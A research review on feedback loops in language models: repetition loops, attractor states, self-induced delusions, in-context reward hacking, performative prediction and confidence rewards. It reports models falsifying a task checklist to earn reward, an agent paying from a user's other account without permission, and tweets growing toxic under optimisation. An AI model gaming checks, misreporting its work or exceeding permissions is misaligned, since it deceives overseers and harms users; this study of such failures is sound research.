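Instruction-tuned models loop much less than GPT-2 did, but the problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pipis and colleagues gave several open models problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a sequence of 30 tokens or words) appeared at least 20 times. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its unadjusted probabilities.

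At low temperature, a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, whose outputs it was trained on, looped in only 4%. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues attribute much of this to steps that the smaller model has failed to learn. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and starts again with probability 0.3. A student that can't tell which of five possible steps is correct will divide the 0.7 among them:

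0.7 / 5 = 0.14 for each step, against 0.3 for starting again

Starting again is now the most likely action, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. A transformer with 85 million parameters behaved much like this on a graph puzzle with five branches. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, below the 20% expected from guessing a branch. A higher temperature broke the loops but did not give the model the knowledge it lacked. When the training examples for a version of the puzzle included some exploration, the model at temperature 1 still wrote responses 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

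They found another cause in a puzzle where the model should have chosen equally among five branches. It had slight preferences that persisted each time it returned to the choice, so greedy decoding kept taking the same branch, nearly 12 times on average. The model's second choice also tended to stay the same, even though greedy decoding never wrote it down, so reinforcement by copying can explain only part of the persistence.

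*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to make models loop, such as long division and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, compared with 7% of AIME problems. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. These are 2025 models, so the figures may not hold for current ones. All kinds of model repeated digits, while repeated statements occurred mainly in reasoning models.

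In those statement loops, the model began repeating ideas before it repeated wording. Duan and colleagues sorted a model's sentences into 200 groups according to its internal state, and found that it kept returning to the same few groups while the sentences still differed. When exact repetition began, the entropy of the model's predictions dropped almost to zero. A filter that checks only for repeated phrases would therefore catch such a loop late.

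### Two copies in conversation

Models can also drift when they talk to copies of themselves. Anthropic reported a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that over 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and a very small vocabulary. One transcript shrinks to "Namaste" and then "[Silence]" (*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*).

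Other models drift toward different topics. The LessWrong post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, by aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, describes conversations in which two copies of a model talked for 30 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 drafted version after version of a "Growth Contract" and asked each other for personal details that neither could supply. Models other than Claude also drift into spiritual language. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted into spiritual or symbolic language before the halfway point and stayed there, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 mostly did not.

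Ko and Geiping tested whether each model has its own end state by having copies of the model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply to a vector that represents its meaning and compared where the debates ended. Their separation score divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Every model scored above 1, which they interpret as separation. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets always includes the spread of both. Two sets with equal spread would score 2 even if they overlapped completely, and four of the eight models scored less than 2.

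The other checks are more convincing. Debates that began with the same statement moved towards different regions depending on the model. The pattern held when neutral roles replaced the opposing ones, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places.

One explanation is that each copy replies with a slightly stronger version of what it has just read. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, which made it slightly "hippie". If each reply were only 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as effusive as the start. Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues describe a more general process in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*. Text that causes its reader to write something similar survives from turn to turn while other text disappears, so self-replicating text tends to accumulate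 without anyone selecting it.

A drive to make text predictable would not explain these results well. Repeated silence is easy to predict, but successive drafts of a contract are less so, and a shared drive should not produce such different conversations. The conversations also have no score, so they resemble wireheading mainly in that the copies lose contact with anything outside the exchange.

### Treating its own actions as evidence

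The loop calculation above goes wrong because the predictor treats the copies it wrote as evidence about a document. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega and colleagues analysed the general problem of an agent mistaking its own actions for evidence about its task. They called such errors delusions.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, illustrate this "auto-suggestive delusion" with a stock trader. An expert knows whether a stock is about to rise, buys if it is and sells if it isn't, and so always makes a profit. A model learns from records of the trades but cannot see what the expert knew. If rises and falls are equally likely, then

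P(profit | the expert bought) = 1

P(profit | the model bought) = 0.5

The model has seen only the expert's trades, so it predicts a profit after its own random purchase too. This prediction is correct for the data, so more data of the same kind won't fix the problem. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own action as an intervention, so that it learns from what happens after it buys but doesn't treat the purchase itself as evidence.

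A language model could mistake its own guess for fact. For example, if it is asked about a research paper and doesn't know the author, it may guess "Maxwell". The name is now in its context window, where it looks like text written by someone who knew, so the model may go on to treat Maxwell as the author. Douglas and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but their experiment used a much simpler system.

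A small transformer was trained on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code were always the same, but the last five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The model learned to expect the lock to open once a player had set the last switches, which was true of experts but not of its own guesses. The KL divergence between its predicted and actual success was 1.3863, the same as for a model that is certain of success when its real chance is one in four.

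Douglas and colleagues then trained the model on its own games, with the failed games marked as failures. The model learned to stop treating its guesses as reliable, and the gap fell to 0.1773, but its accuracy at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

They also describe a related error about future actions, "predictor-policy incoherence". In their card game, three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the time after a diamond and half the time after a heart, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners will therefore usually start with a heart, even though it would play two more diamonds and win if it started with a diamond. It usually avoids the best opening because the players it learned from usually failed to follow a diamond with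 two more.

The padlock model looks a little like an agent in Ring and Orseau's delusion box, since it predicts a success that hasn't happened. But their reward-seeking agent feeds itself false observations because they raise its reward, whereas the padlock model gains nothing from its error. Training on real outcomes corrected the padlock model, but an agent that had learned to fake its reward would only receive more reward for faking it.

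### Raising a score inside the context window

A model can optimise for feedback in its context without being trained. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed models their earlier responses with a numerical reward for each and asked them to try again. The responses improved as these scored attempts accumulated, even when the same model had assigned the rewards.

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, studied how this can go wrong. They say that in-context reward hacking has occurred between a starting state w₀ and a later state wₙ if

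R(wₙ) > R(w₀) and S(wₙ) > S(w₀)

where R is the objective given to the model and S is a harmful side effect. This is broader than the everyday sense of reward hacking, because it covers a model that really does achieve its objective but causes harm on the way.

*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes the experiments in full. In one, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories in the style of four news organisations. In each round it tried to write a more engaging tweet than the last, GPT-3.5 chose between them, and the winner became the starting point for the next round. Engagement and toxicity rose over about ten rounds. For example, after a deadly crowd crush in Seoul, GPT-4 asked for prayers in its first tweet and blamed "FAULTY leadership" in its final one.

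Average toxicity scores stayed at roughly 0.1 or below on a scale from 0 to 1, so the tweets became harsher but mostly not extreme. The engagement figures were also GPT-3.5's estimates rather than measurements of how real readers responded. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxicity reduced the effect but did not remove it. Within the Claude 3 family, the effect was stronger in larger models.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used simulated tools for tasks such as paying bills, and the simulator sometimes returned errors. One agent had to send $332, but the account held too little. It tried to add funds, failed, looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of those without asking. On average, the agents' violations became more severe with each error. Later stages of a task might be riskier anyway, but GPT-3.5 also committed more violations when Pan and colleagues made errors more frequent.

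Neither experiment shows wireheading, because the agent did send the money and the tweets did appeal more to the judge. The models achieved objectives that left out something important, which is an ordinary specification problem. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) tries to have models fix such flaws themselves. Models exploited flaws in their written instructions 50–70% of the time at first, but when they could criticise and rewrite the instructions, they typically removed the flaw in over 90% of cases. Feedback can also be wrong. In *COBALT* (2026), recent models changed their code to satisfy incorrect test results, although they could not edit the tests.

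In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) found something closer to wireheading. A model had to report on a checklist of research tasks it had not finished, and it got a high reward only if it edited the file to show them as complete. After a failed attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to improve and tried again in the same context window. GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with reflection. In the other models tested, that rate was as high as 97%.

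Extra attempts alone don't explain the 2%. If GPT-4o-mini had a 0.03% chance of editing the checklist on each attempt, it would probably have done so at least once in 10,000 tries. Even at that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed only about 0.3% of the time. The reward and the reflections must have helped it find the strategy.

The experiment made cheating unusually attractive, because no honest report could earn a high reward and the prompts told the model to look for improvements. In some runs the model also tried to finish the tasks, although its instructions said it was too late. So the 97% figure shows what a model can discover under pressure, but it doesn't estimate how often models cheat in normal use.

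Still, editing the checklist counts as wireheading and as reward tampering in the narrow sense, because the model falsified the record that determined its score. McKee-Reid and colleagues use "reward tampering" only for changing the reward function itself, which no model did through reflection alone.

### Invented turns and rewritten notes

A model receives a chat as a single text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. If the model writes the marker for a user turn itself, it can go on to write the user's message, and may then continue as if the user had sent it. For example, it could write "yes, go ahead" in the user's turn and then act as if it had permission.

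A commenter on the LessWrong post about self-conversation, wyatt_walls, noticed that one reply by Claude Opus 4.5 began with the label for a human's turn and a note that the conversation had finished. The model then claimed to be the human facilitator. One of the post's authors replied that the label was a plausible cause but that they had seen this only once, so the evidence is thin. If the label was the cause, this was auto-suggestive delusion, in which the model took a label it had written itself as evidence about who was speaking. It wasn't wireheading, because nothing rewarded the claim.

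An invented tool result could have the same effect. If a coding model wrote "all tests passed" where the test program's output belonged, its next steps would be based on a false result. This would be wireheading only if the invented line also counted towards the model's score. The same condition applies to notes the model rewrites. The edited checklist is the closest example here, though it misled the scorer and the user rather than the model's own later steps. Developers would need a log of what each tool returned and who changed each file, stored where the model can't write to it, to detect either problem reliably.

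## What changes when a prediction affects what is being predicted?

A forecast can change the outcome it describes if people act on it. When depositors read that a run on their bank is likely, some withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. A predictor that takes such effects into account can raise its score by predicting the world better or by making the world easier to predict. The second is impossible during pretraining, because the text already exists, but it becomes possible once a system's outputs help determine what it will have to predict later.

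### Two accurate forecasts

Suppose an event has probability f(p) after a predictor announces probability p, and that f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(0.95) = 0.95. Either announcement would be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such forecasts fixed points, or self-fulfilling, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

The two forecasts earn different log scores. The log score is the log loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, announcing p when the real probability is q earns on average

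S(p, q) = q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This comes to about −0.69 for the forecast of 0.5 and −0.20 for the forecast of 0.95. A predictor that counts its own influence will prefer to announce 0.95, which makes the outcome more predictable.

If the event's probability stayed at 0.5 whatever the predictor said, the log score would discourage the same announcement of 0.95, which would earn −1.52 on average. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for any fixed probability q of the event, reporting q earns more on average than reporting anything else. This guarantee holds only if the report doesn't change q. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated in 1956 that the forecaster must be unable to influence the event, and that most later work has made the same assumption.

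*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an essay that preceded Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, proves that any symmetric strictly proper rule gives the more extreme of two accurate forecasts the higher score. An asymmetric rule can instead favour a particular outcome, even if that makes the world less predictable.

Neither kind of rule accounts for whether the outcome is good. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the published forecast affects the probability of a run, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if published. Under the log score, 0.6 scores lowest and 0.1 and 0.9 score the same, even though the bank probably survives at 0.1 and probably fails at 0.9.

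### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

One might expect such a predictor to be accurate at least, even if it chooses which accurate forecast to make. In general it isn't. Suppose that announcements have a modest effect:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p

The only accurate forecast is 0.8. Now score the predictor by 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This quadratic score is also strictly proper. The average score after announcing p is

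0.4 + 0.95p − 0.5p²

which is highest at p = 0.95. The predictor therefore announces 95%, although the event then has a probability of only about 84%. It earns 0.851 on average, against 0.840 for the accurate forecast. Under the log score the best announcement is about 0.87, and the real probability is then about 0.82.

Near the accurate forecast, a small exaggeration costs almost nothing in accuracy, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. The gain from a more predictable world grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration, so some exaggeration pays. For the quadratic score and an influence of constant slope α, the two effects balance where

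p − f(p) = α(p − ½)

as long as that p lies between 0 and 1. The error is larger when the predictor has more influence and when its announcement is further from even odds.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* compares the predictor to a trader who has bought many contracts that pay $1 if the predicted event happens. If buying a few more at too high a price makes the event more likely, the contracts the trader already owns can gain more value than the trader loses on the new ones.

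Changing the scoring rule helps only in a narrow case. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there is some f for which the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate, even when only one accurate forecast exists. If f is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, excluding forecasts that assign an outcome a probability of 0 or 1. For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the predictor's influence can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired. But that rule must penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

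They also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes and a quadratic score. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.100, and in a quarter of the worlds it was more than 0.138. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it. This is consistent with the later result because Chan assumed particular forms of influence and only two outcomes.

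This analysis applies to a predictor that accurately models how its announcements change the world and picks the announcement with the highest expected score. A language model trained on log loss does not necessarily do either.

### Would a text predictor learn to steer?

In 2019, Steven Byrnes argued that a system trained only to fill in missing data might start to steer its future inputs in an "interactive environment", where those inputs depend on its earlier outputs. Suppose developers ask it to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is" and then train it on journal articles about whatever material it names. The candidates are pyrite, whose articles tend to be confusing, and hematite, whose articles are clear. If the system scores each answer by the coherence of the whole story, including the articles to come, it may choose hematite because those articles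 will be easier to predict.

A commenter replied that this would be a mistake in probability. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.6 to pyrite, followed by one of 100 equally likely articles, and 0.4 to hematite, followed by one of four equally likely articles. Each pyrite text then has a probability of 0.006 and each hematite text 0.1. The most likely single text is about hematite, but the pyrite texts still add up to 0.6, so a system that samples from its probabilities will say pyrite more often. Only a search for the most likely whole text, such as beam search, would wrongly choose hematite.

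Byrnes accepted that the inference was illogical but thought a system might make it anyway. If a system believes X is likely and Y is unlikely, and then learns that X causes Y, it should raise its estimate of Y. But it might lower its estimate of X instead, as people often do. A system that compares only a few possible stories, rather than summing over all of them, seems especially prone to this.

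Byrnes had imagined a system that interrupts a news report to write that it is trapped in a computer and needs an input of zeros, because zeros would be easy to predict. The commenter also objected that gradient descent would discourage this plea because it is a bad prediction of the report's next words, even if the zeros that followed were easy to predict. Byrnes answered that steering could still arise as a side effect of habits that training does reward, such as looking for a larger context that explains the next word. That is possible, but it is no reason to expect the side effect to be common or strong. Byrnes described the essay as brainstorming.

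In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, also from 2019, characters discussing a prediction machine make several such arguments. An intern notes that several forecasts may be self-fulfilling, so the machine must choose between them. A mathematician objects that the machine doesn't choose, because its training moves each output towards what happened, whereas reinforcement learning moves outputs towards whatever earned more reward. The machine might therefore never settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, and its forecasts could drift or cycle instead.

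An economist in the story compares training to a prediction market, where traders profit from knowing things that others don't. If parts of the machine compete in this way, a part could gain by causing events that only it can foresee, which would make the world less predictable to its rivals. This incentive is the opposite of the one in the f(p) example. Demski later wrote that the ending was meant partly to suggest that none of the characters had got it right, and described the argument for making the world more chaotic as speculative.

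Forecasts can also become self-fulfilling without the predictor steering toward an outcome. In a discussion that followed the story, a commenter imagined someone who keeps asking the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and its next answers are even easier to follow. The person and the machine settle into a predictable pattern, even though the machine is only fitting its data.

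### The dark room

A related argument arises in neuroscience, where some theories hold that brains minimise surprise. The best known is Karl Friston's free-energy principle, in which surprise is in effect the log loss of an organism's model on its sensory input. Critics object that an animal that minimises surprise should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) replies that surprise depends on what the animal expects. A dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that has evolved or developed to live in one. If a creature's model gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1, each moment of darkness has a surprise of 3.3 bits and each moment of light 0.15 bits, so the creature will leave a dark room.

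The reply works, but it relies on the animal's expectations for most of the explanation. The theory still has to explain why an animal expects food, company and daylight, and if it can assume any expectation it needs, it can fit almost any behaviour. The dispute continued in 2020, when Sun and Firestone raised the problem again and Seth (2020) and others responded.

Friston and colleagues' reply works for a language model only while the model expects varied text. A model pretrained on varied text does, and plain samples from GPT-2 were less predictable than human writing. But training can change a model's probabilities in hours, whereas evolution fixes an animal's deepest expectations over many generations. If training rewards low surprise on text the model writes itself, the model can come to expect repetitive text, its equivalent of the dark room.

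### A test for hidden incentives

Some proposals for using AI safely rely on predictors that don't steer what they are predicting. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using language models as predictors to do slightly superhuman work. It assumes that the model makes each output the best prediction it can, and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

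*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents tests of which training methods satisfy an assumption like this. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the distribution of its own inputs. An incentive to do so is hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and changing the training method can reveal it.

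In their main test, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. A system that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −½. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards a weight of zero, so the learner should maximise only its current reward and learn to defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test because it is acting as if future rewards counted.

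The second test used supervised learning. The system predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but makes the first number fully predictable afterward.

Learners passed both tests under ordinary gradient training. Some failed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners failed more often when the population was larger and the replacements more frequent.

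They found two ways an outer loop could reveal the incentive. The simpler one is to evaluate learners over several rounds, which can reward those that invest in later rounds. When they used REINFORCE as the outer loop and gave it the total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one round. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it evaluated learners on a single round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher, and the outer loop copies it.

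One form of Q-learning failed even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But the learner tends to repeat itself, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −½, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. An occasional defection after cooperating earns ½ and raises the estimate for defecting, but if the learner then switches to defecting, its next defection earns −½ and lowers the estimate again. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time because it credited its current move with the benefit of its previous one, without planning for later rounds.

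Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the outer loop no longer favours the learner that cooperated. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although with ten learners and replacement after every step it still reached as much as 20%.

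It did not work well in a more realistic simulation, where a recommender predicted which news articles users would click. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw tended to leave. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user remained. Some of this change would happen with any recommender. The additional change from population-based training appeared only among learners with more than about 60% accuracy, so a learner may pass such a test only because it is inaccurate.

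Developers of language models rarely use population-based training in this form, but they do compare training runs and keep the settings that worked best. *Non-myopia stories* describes this as a weak outer loop and leaves open whether it is strong enough to matter. Picking the best of 100 runs provides less than 7 bits of information, which is very little compared with the information in the training text. The essay also describes a more direct route, in which a model's performance determines which documents it sees next, so the model could gain by doing badly early on and receiving easier ones.

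### Applying the test to a language model

In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023), David Krueger suggested running the prisoner's dilemma on pretrained language models. Pretraining should produce a consequence-blind model, one that ignores the effects of its predictions, but Krueger wanted to check for exceptions.

The original test evaluates learning algorithms, so it includes no method for giving a finished model its goal. One option is to explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. Krueger preferred to train the model further on the game, using reinforcement learning that counts only the present reward. If the model still cooperated, he would take that as fairly strong evidence that it was dangerous and would restrict its use until someone had investigated.

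A commenter objected that the model might only be imitating an agent that cares about the future. Human writing contains many such agents and much discussion of the prisoner's dilemma. Krueger had himself raised imitation as a more mundane cause of failure that would worry him less. Another suggestion was to test the model far from its training data, for example in an invented language, so that simple imitation would not carry over.

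Training with REINFORCE creates a further difficulty, because the model must sometimes defect to learn that defecting earns more reward. If imitation led a model to cooperate 99.9% of the time at first, it would defect only about once in 1,000 rounds and might appear to fail the test for a long time. A fair test would have to start copies of the model at different rates of cooperation and see where each ends up. Even a pass would be inconclusive because, as Krueger noted, a capable model might recognise the game from the published paper and behave accordingly.

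### Blocking the gradient through the world

One remedy is to train the predictor to match the world without training it to change the world. When a forecast affects the outcome, the slope of the score has two parts:

dS/dp = ∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂q) × f′(p)

The first part rewards moving the forecast closer to the real probability, and the second rewards changing that probability. A stop-gradient sets the second part to zero. (This differs from blocking gradients between positions inside a transformer, which researchers did to measure preparation for later tokens.)

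Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that a predictor trained this way can settle only on accurate forecasts. If f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p again and the first forecast is 0.5, the event has a probability of 0.725, which becomes the next forecast. The following forecasts are 0.781 and 0.795, and the sequence approaches 0.8 instead of the exaggerated forecast of 0.95.

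Supervised learning on new outcomes does this without special code, because the training program treats each outcome as given and adjusts only the prediction. REINFORCE doesn't, because it makes an announcement more likely if a high score followed, even when the score was high because the announcement changed the outcome. With the same log score and the same f, supervised learning would therefore lead to 0.8 and reinforcement learning to about 0.87.

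When the gradient is blocked, the accurate forecast that the predictor reaches can depend on where it starts. In the bank example, a predictor that starts at 0.55 moves down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.65 moves up to 0.9, so whether the bank probably fails depends on an arbitrary starting value. Treutlein and Hudson still think this is safer than letting the predictor choose, because the predictor does not select the result to serve a goal. The predictions may also never settle. If f(p) = 1 − p, as with a warning that people heed, a predictor that starts at 0.3 and always adopts the latest probability will alternate between 0.3 and 0.7, although smaller steps would take it to 0.5.

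The block can also fail in less visible ways. Treutlein and Hudson note that a search over training settings that selects for the lowest total loss would favour methods that bypass the block, much as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did. A model may also learn a different objective that happens to match accurate prediction during training but diverges from it later.

### Scoring only the predictions nobody reads

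The other remedy removes the influence. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed that a predictor should forecast a world in which no one sees its answer. In practice, a random device hides the answer in a small fraction ε of cases. Only then does the predictor receive a score based on what happens, and in all other cases it receives a constant. Its expected score is

ε × S(p, q₀) + (1 − ε) × constant

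where q₀ is the probability of the event when nobody reads the forecast. Since p cannot affect q₀, a strictly proper rule works as intended and the best report is q₀.

The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which it was never published. Suppose a run on the bank has a probability of 0.3 if no forecast appears. The predictor reports 0.3, the newspaper prints it, and the probability falls to about 0.25 by Oesterheld and colleagues' formula. The error is small here but could be large for a forecast that causes panic, and readers most need accuracy when they will act on the forecast. If ε is 1%, the predictor also learns from only one case in 100. The answer must stay hidden from other machines as well as people, and a second predictor whose published answers resemble the hidden one could bring back the influence.

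Pretraining already resembles this scheme, because teacher forcing keeps the model's guesses out of the text. Hiding the model's own tokens from it during generation would also remove the influence, but the model could not then use its earlier reasoning to reach an answer.

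## What happens when a model is rewarded for confidence in its own text?

Some developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for being confident in its own text. This restores the incentive that teacher forcing removes, because the model both chooses the text and supplies the probabilities that score it. Accuracy usually rises at first, sometimes by nearly as much as it does in training with correct answers. With enough training, accuracy often falls again while the reward keeps rising. By then, some reward formulas lead the model to pad its answers with easy material or repeat itself, while others lead it to write almost nothing or give every question the same answer.

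### Why use confidence as a reward?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code normally needs an answer key or a set of tests, which someone has to write and which may not exist for problems that no expert can solve. Measuring a model's confidence takes very little compute and gives some indication of whether the model is right. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, compare the model to a student in an exam who gets no feedback and revises an answer until it feels right. They found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy, while confidence in the early tokens was not very informative.

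*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which rewarding low entropy is informative. The model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. Even if the correlation holds at the start, training can destroy it by favouring anything that raises confidence.

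Researchers have tried several measures of confidence. In these formulas, p_t is the model's distribution over next tokens at step t, y_t is the token it wrote, and T is the length of the response.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(uniform ‖ p_t) |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p_t), where H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) over all tokens v |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ ln p_t(y_t) |
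| Sequence probability | Π p_t(y_t), the product over all steps |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among N responses, otherwise 0 |

The average log-probability is the log loss on the model's own text with its sign reversed. When the model samples from its own distribution, the expected value of −ln p_t(y_t) at each step is the entropy H(p_t), so the log-probability reward and the token-entropy reward differ mainly in noise.

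Self-certainty looks similar but measures something else. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the quantity it averages is

KL(uniform ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ ln(V × p(v))

Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however unlikely the token is. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17 nats and a self-certainty of 2.08. A model that gives two tokens 0.499 each and the others 0.001 each has a much higher entropy, 0.71 nats, but its self-certainty is also higher, at 2.42. The second model scores as more certain, even though it is split evenly between two tokens, because it gives the other two less probability. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, so self-certainty depends largely on how little probability the model gives to tokens it would never write.

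Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For each question, the program samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training therefore favours responses that score above their group's average.

### Gains without an answer key

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method whose only reward is self-certainty. They trained models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and compared the results with those from the same training with rewards for correct answers. The accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B were as follows.

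| Benchmark | Before training | Self-certainty | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code outputs) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

Training on self-certainty produced about three quarters of the gain on mathematics that training on ground truth did. It did better than ground truth on code, which neither run trained on. With Qwen2.5-14B, the model trained on self-certainty also scored slightly higher on MATH500, with 77.0% against 75.8%.

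Some of these gains have little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 0.2% on GSM8K before training because it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, and it scored 71.1% afterward. Much of that improvement presumably came from learning to answer in the expected form.

Prabhudesai and colleagues measured the effect of answer format in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions. They rewarded low token entropy in one run and only correct formatting of the answer in another. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 57.7% with the entropy reward and to 52.8% with the format reward, so format could account for about a third of the gain. Random rewards also raised accuracy to 52.8%, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiments they severely degraded the performance of Qwen2.5-3B.

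### Padding with solved problems

In Intuitor, the policy scores its own responses, so the scorer changes during training. Zhao and colleagues also tried using a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer. With this scorer, the policy began to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer around the 100th update. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy on the validation problems collapsed.

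This is a clear case of a model raising its score by filling its context with easy text. Padding lowers average token entropy just as it lowers average log loss. If the model writes 200 tokens of real reasoning at an average of 0.6 nats, then 800 tokens of a problem it has mastered at 0.02 nats, the average is

(200 × 0.6 + 800 × 0.02) / 1000 = 0.136 nats

Adding a token improves the score if its entropy is below the current average and worsens it if its entropy is above, whatever the token is about. The tokens that worsen it include words the model might use to switch to another approach. Yang and colleagues report that entropy minimisation can eventually make models leave out these transitional words, and that their reasoning suffers.

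Sequence probability has the opposite bias, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. The 800 tokens of padding would divide it by e¹⁶, or about nine million. A model can raise this score by writing less. At 0.6 nats per token, the 200 tokens of reasoning have a typical log-probability of −120, whereas a bare answer of 10 tokens has −6.

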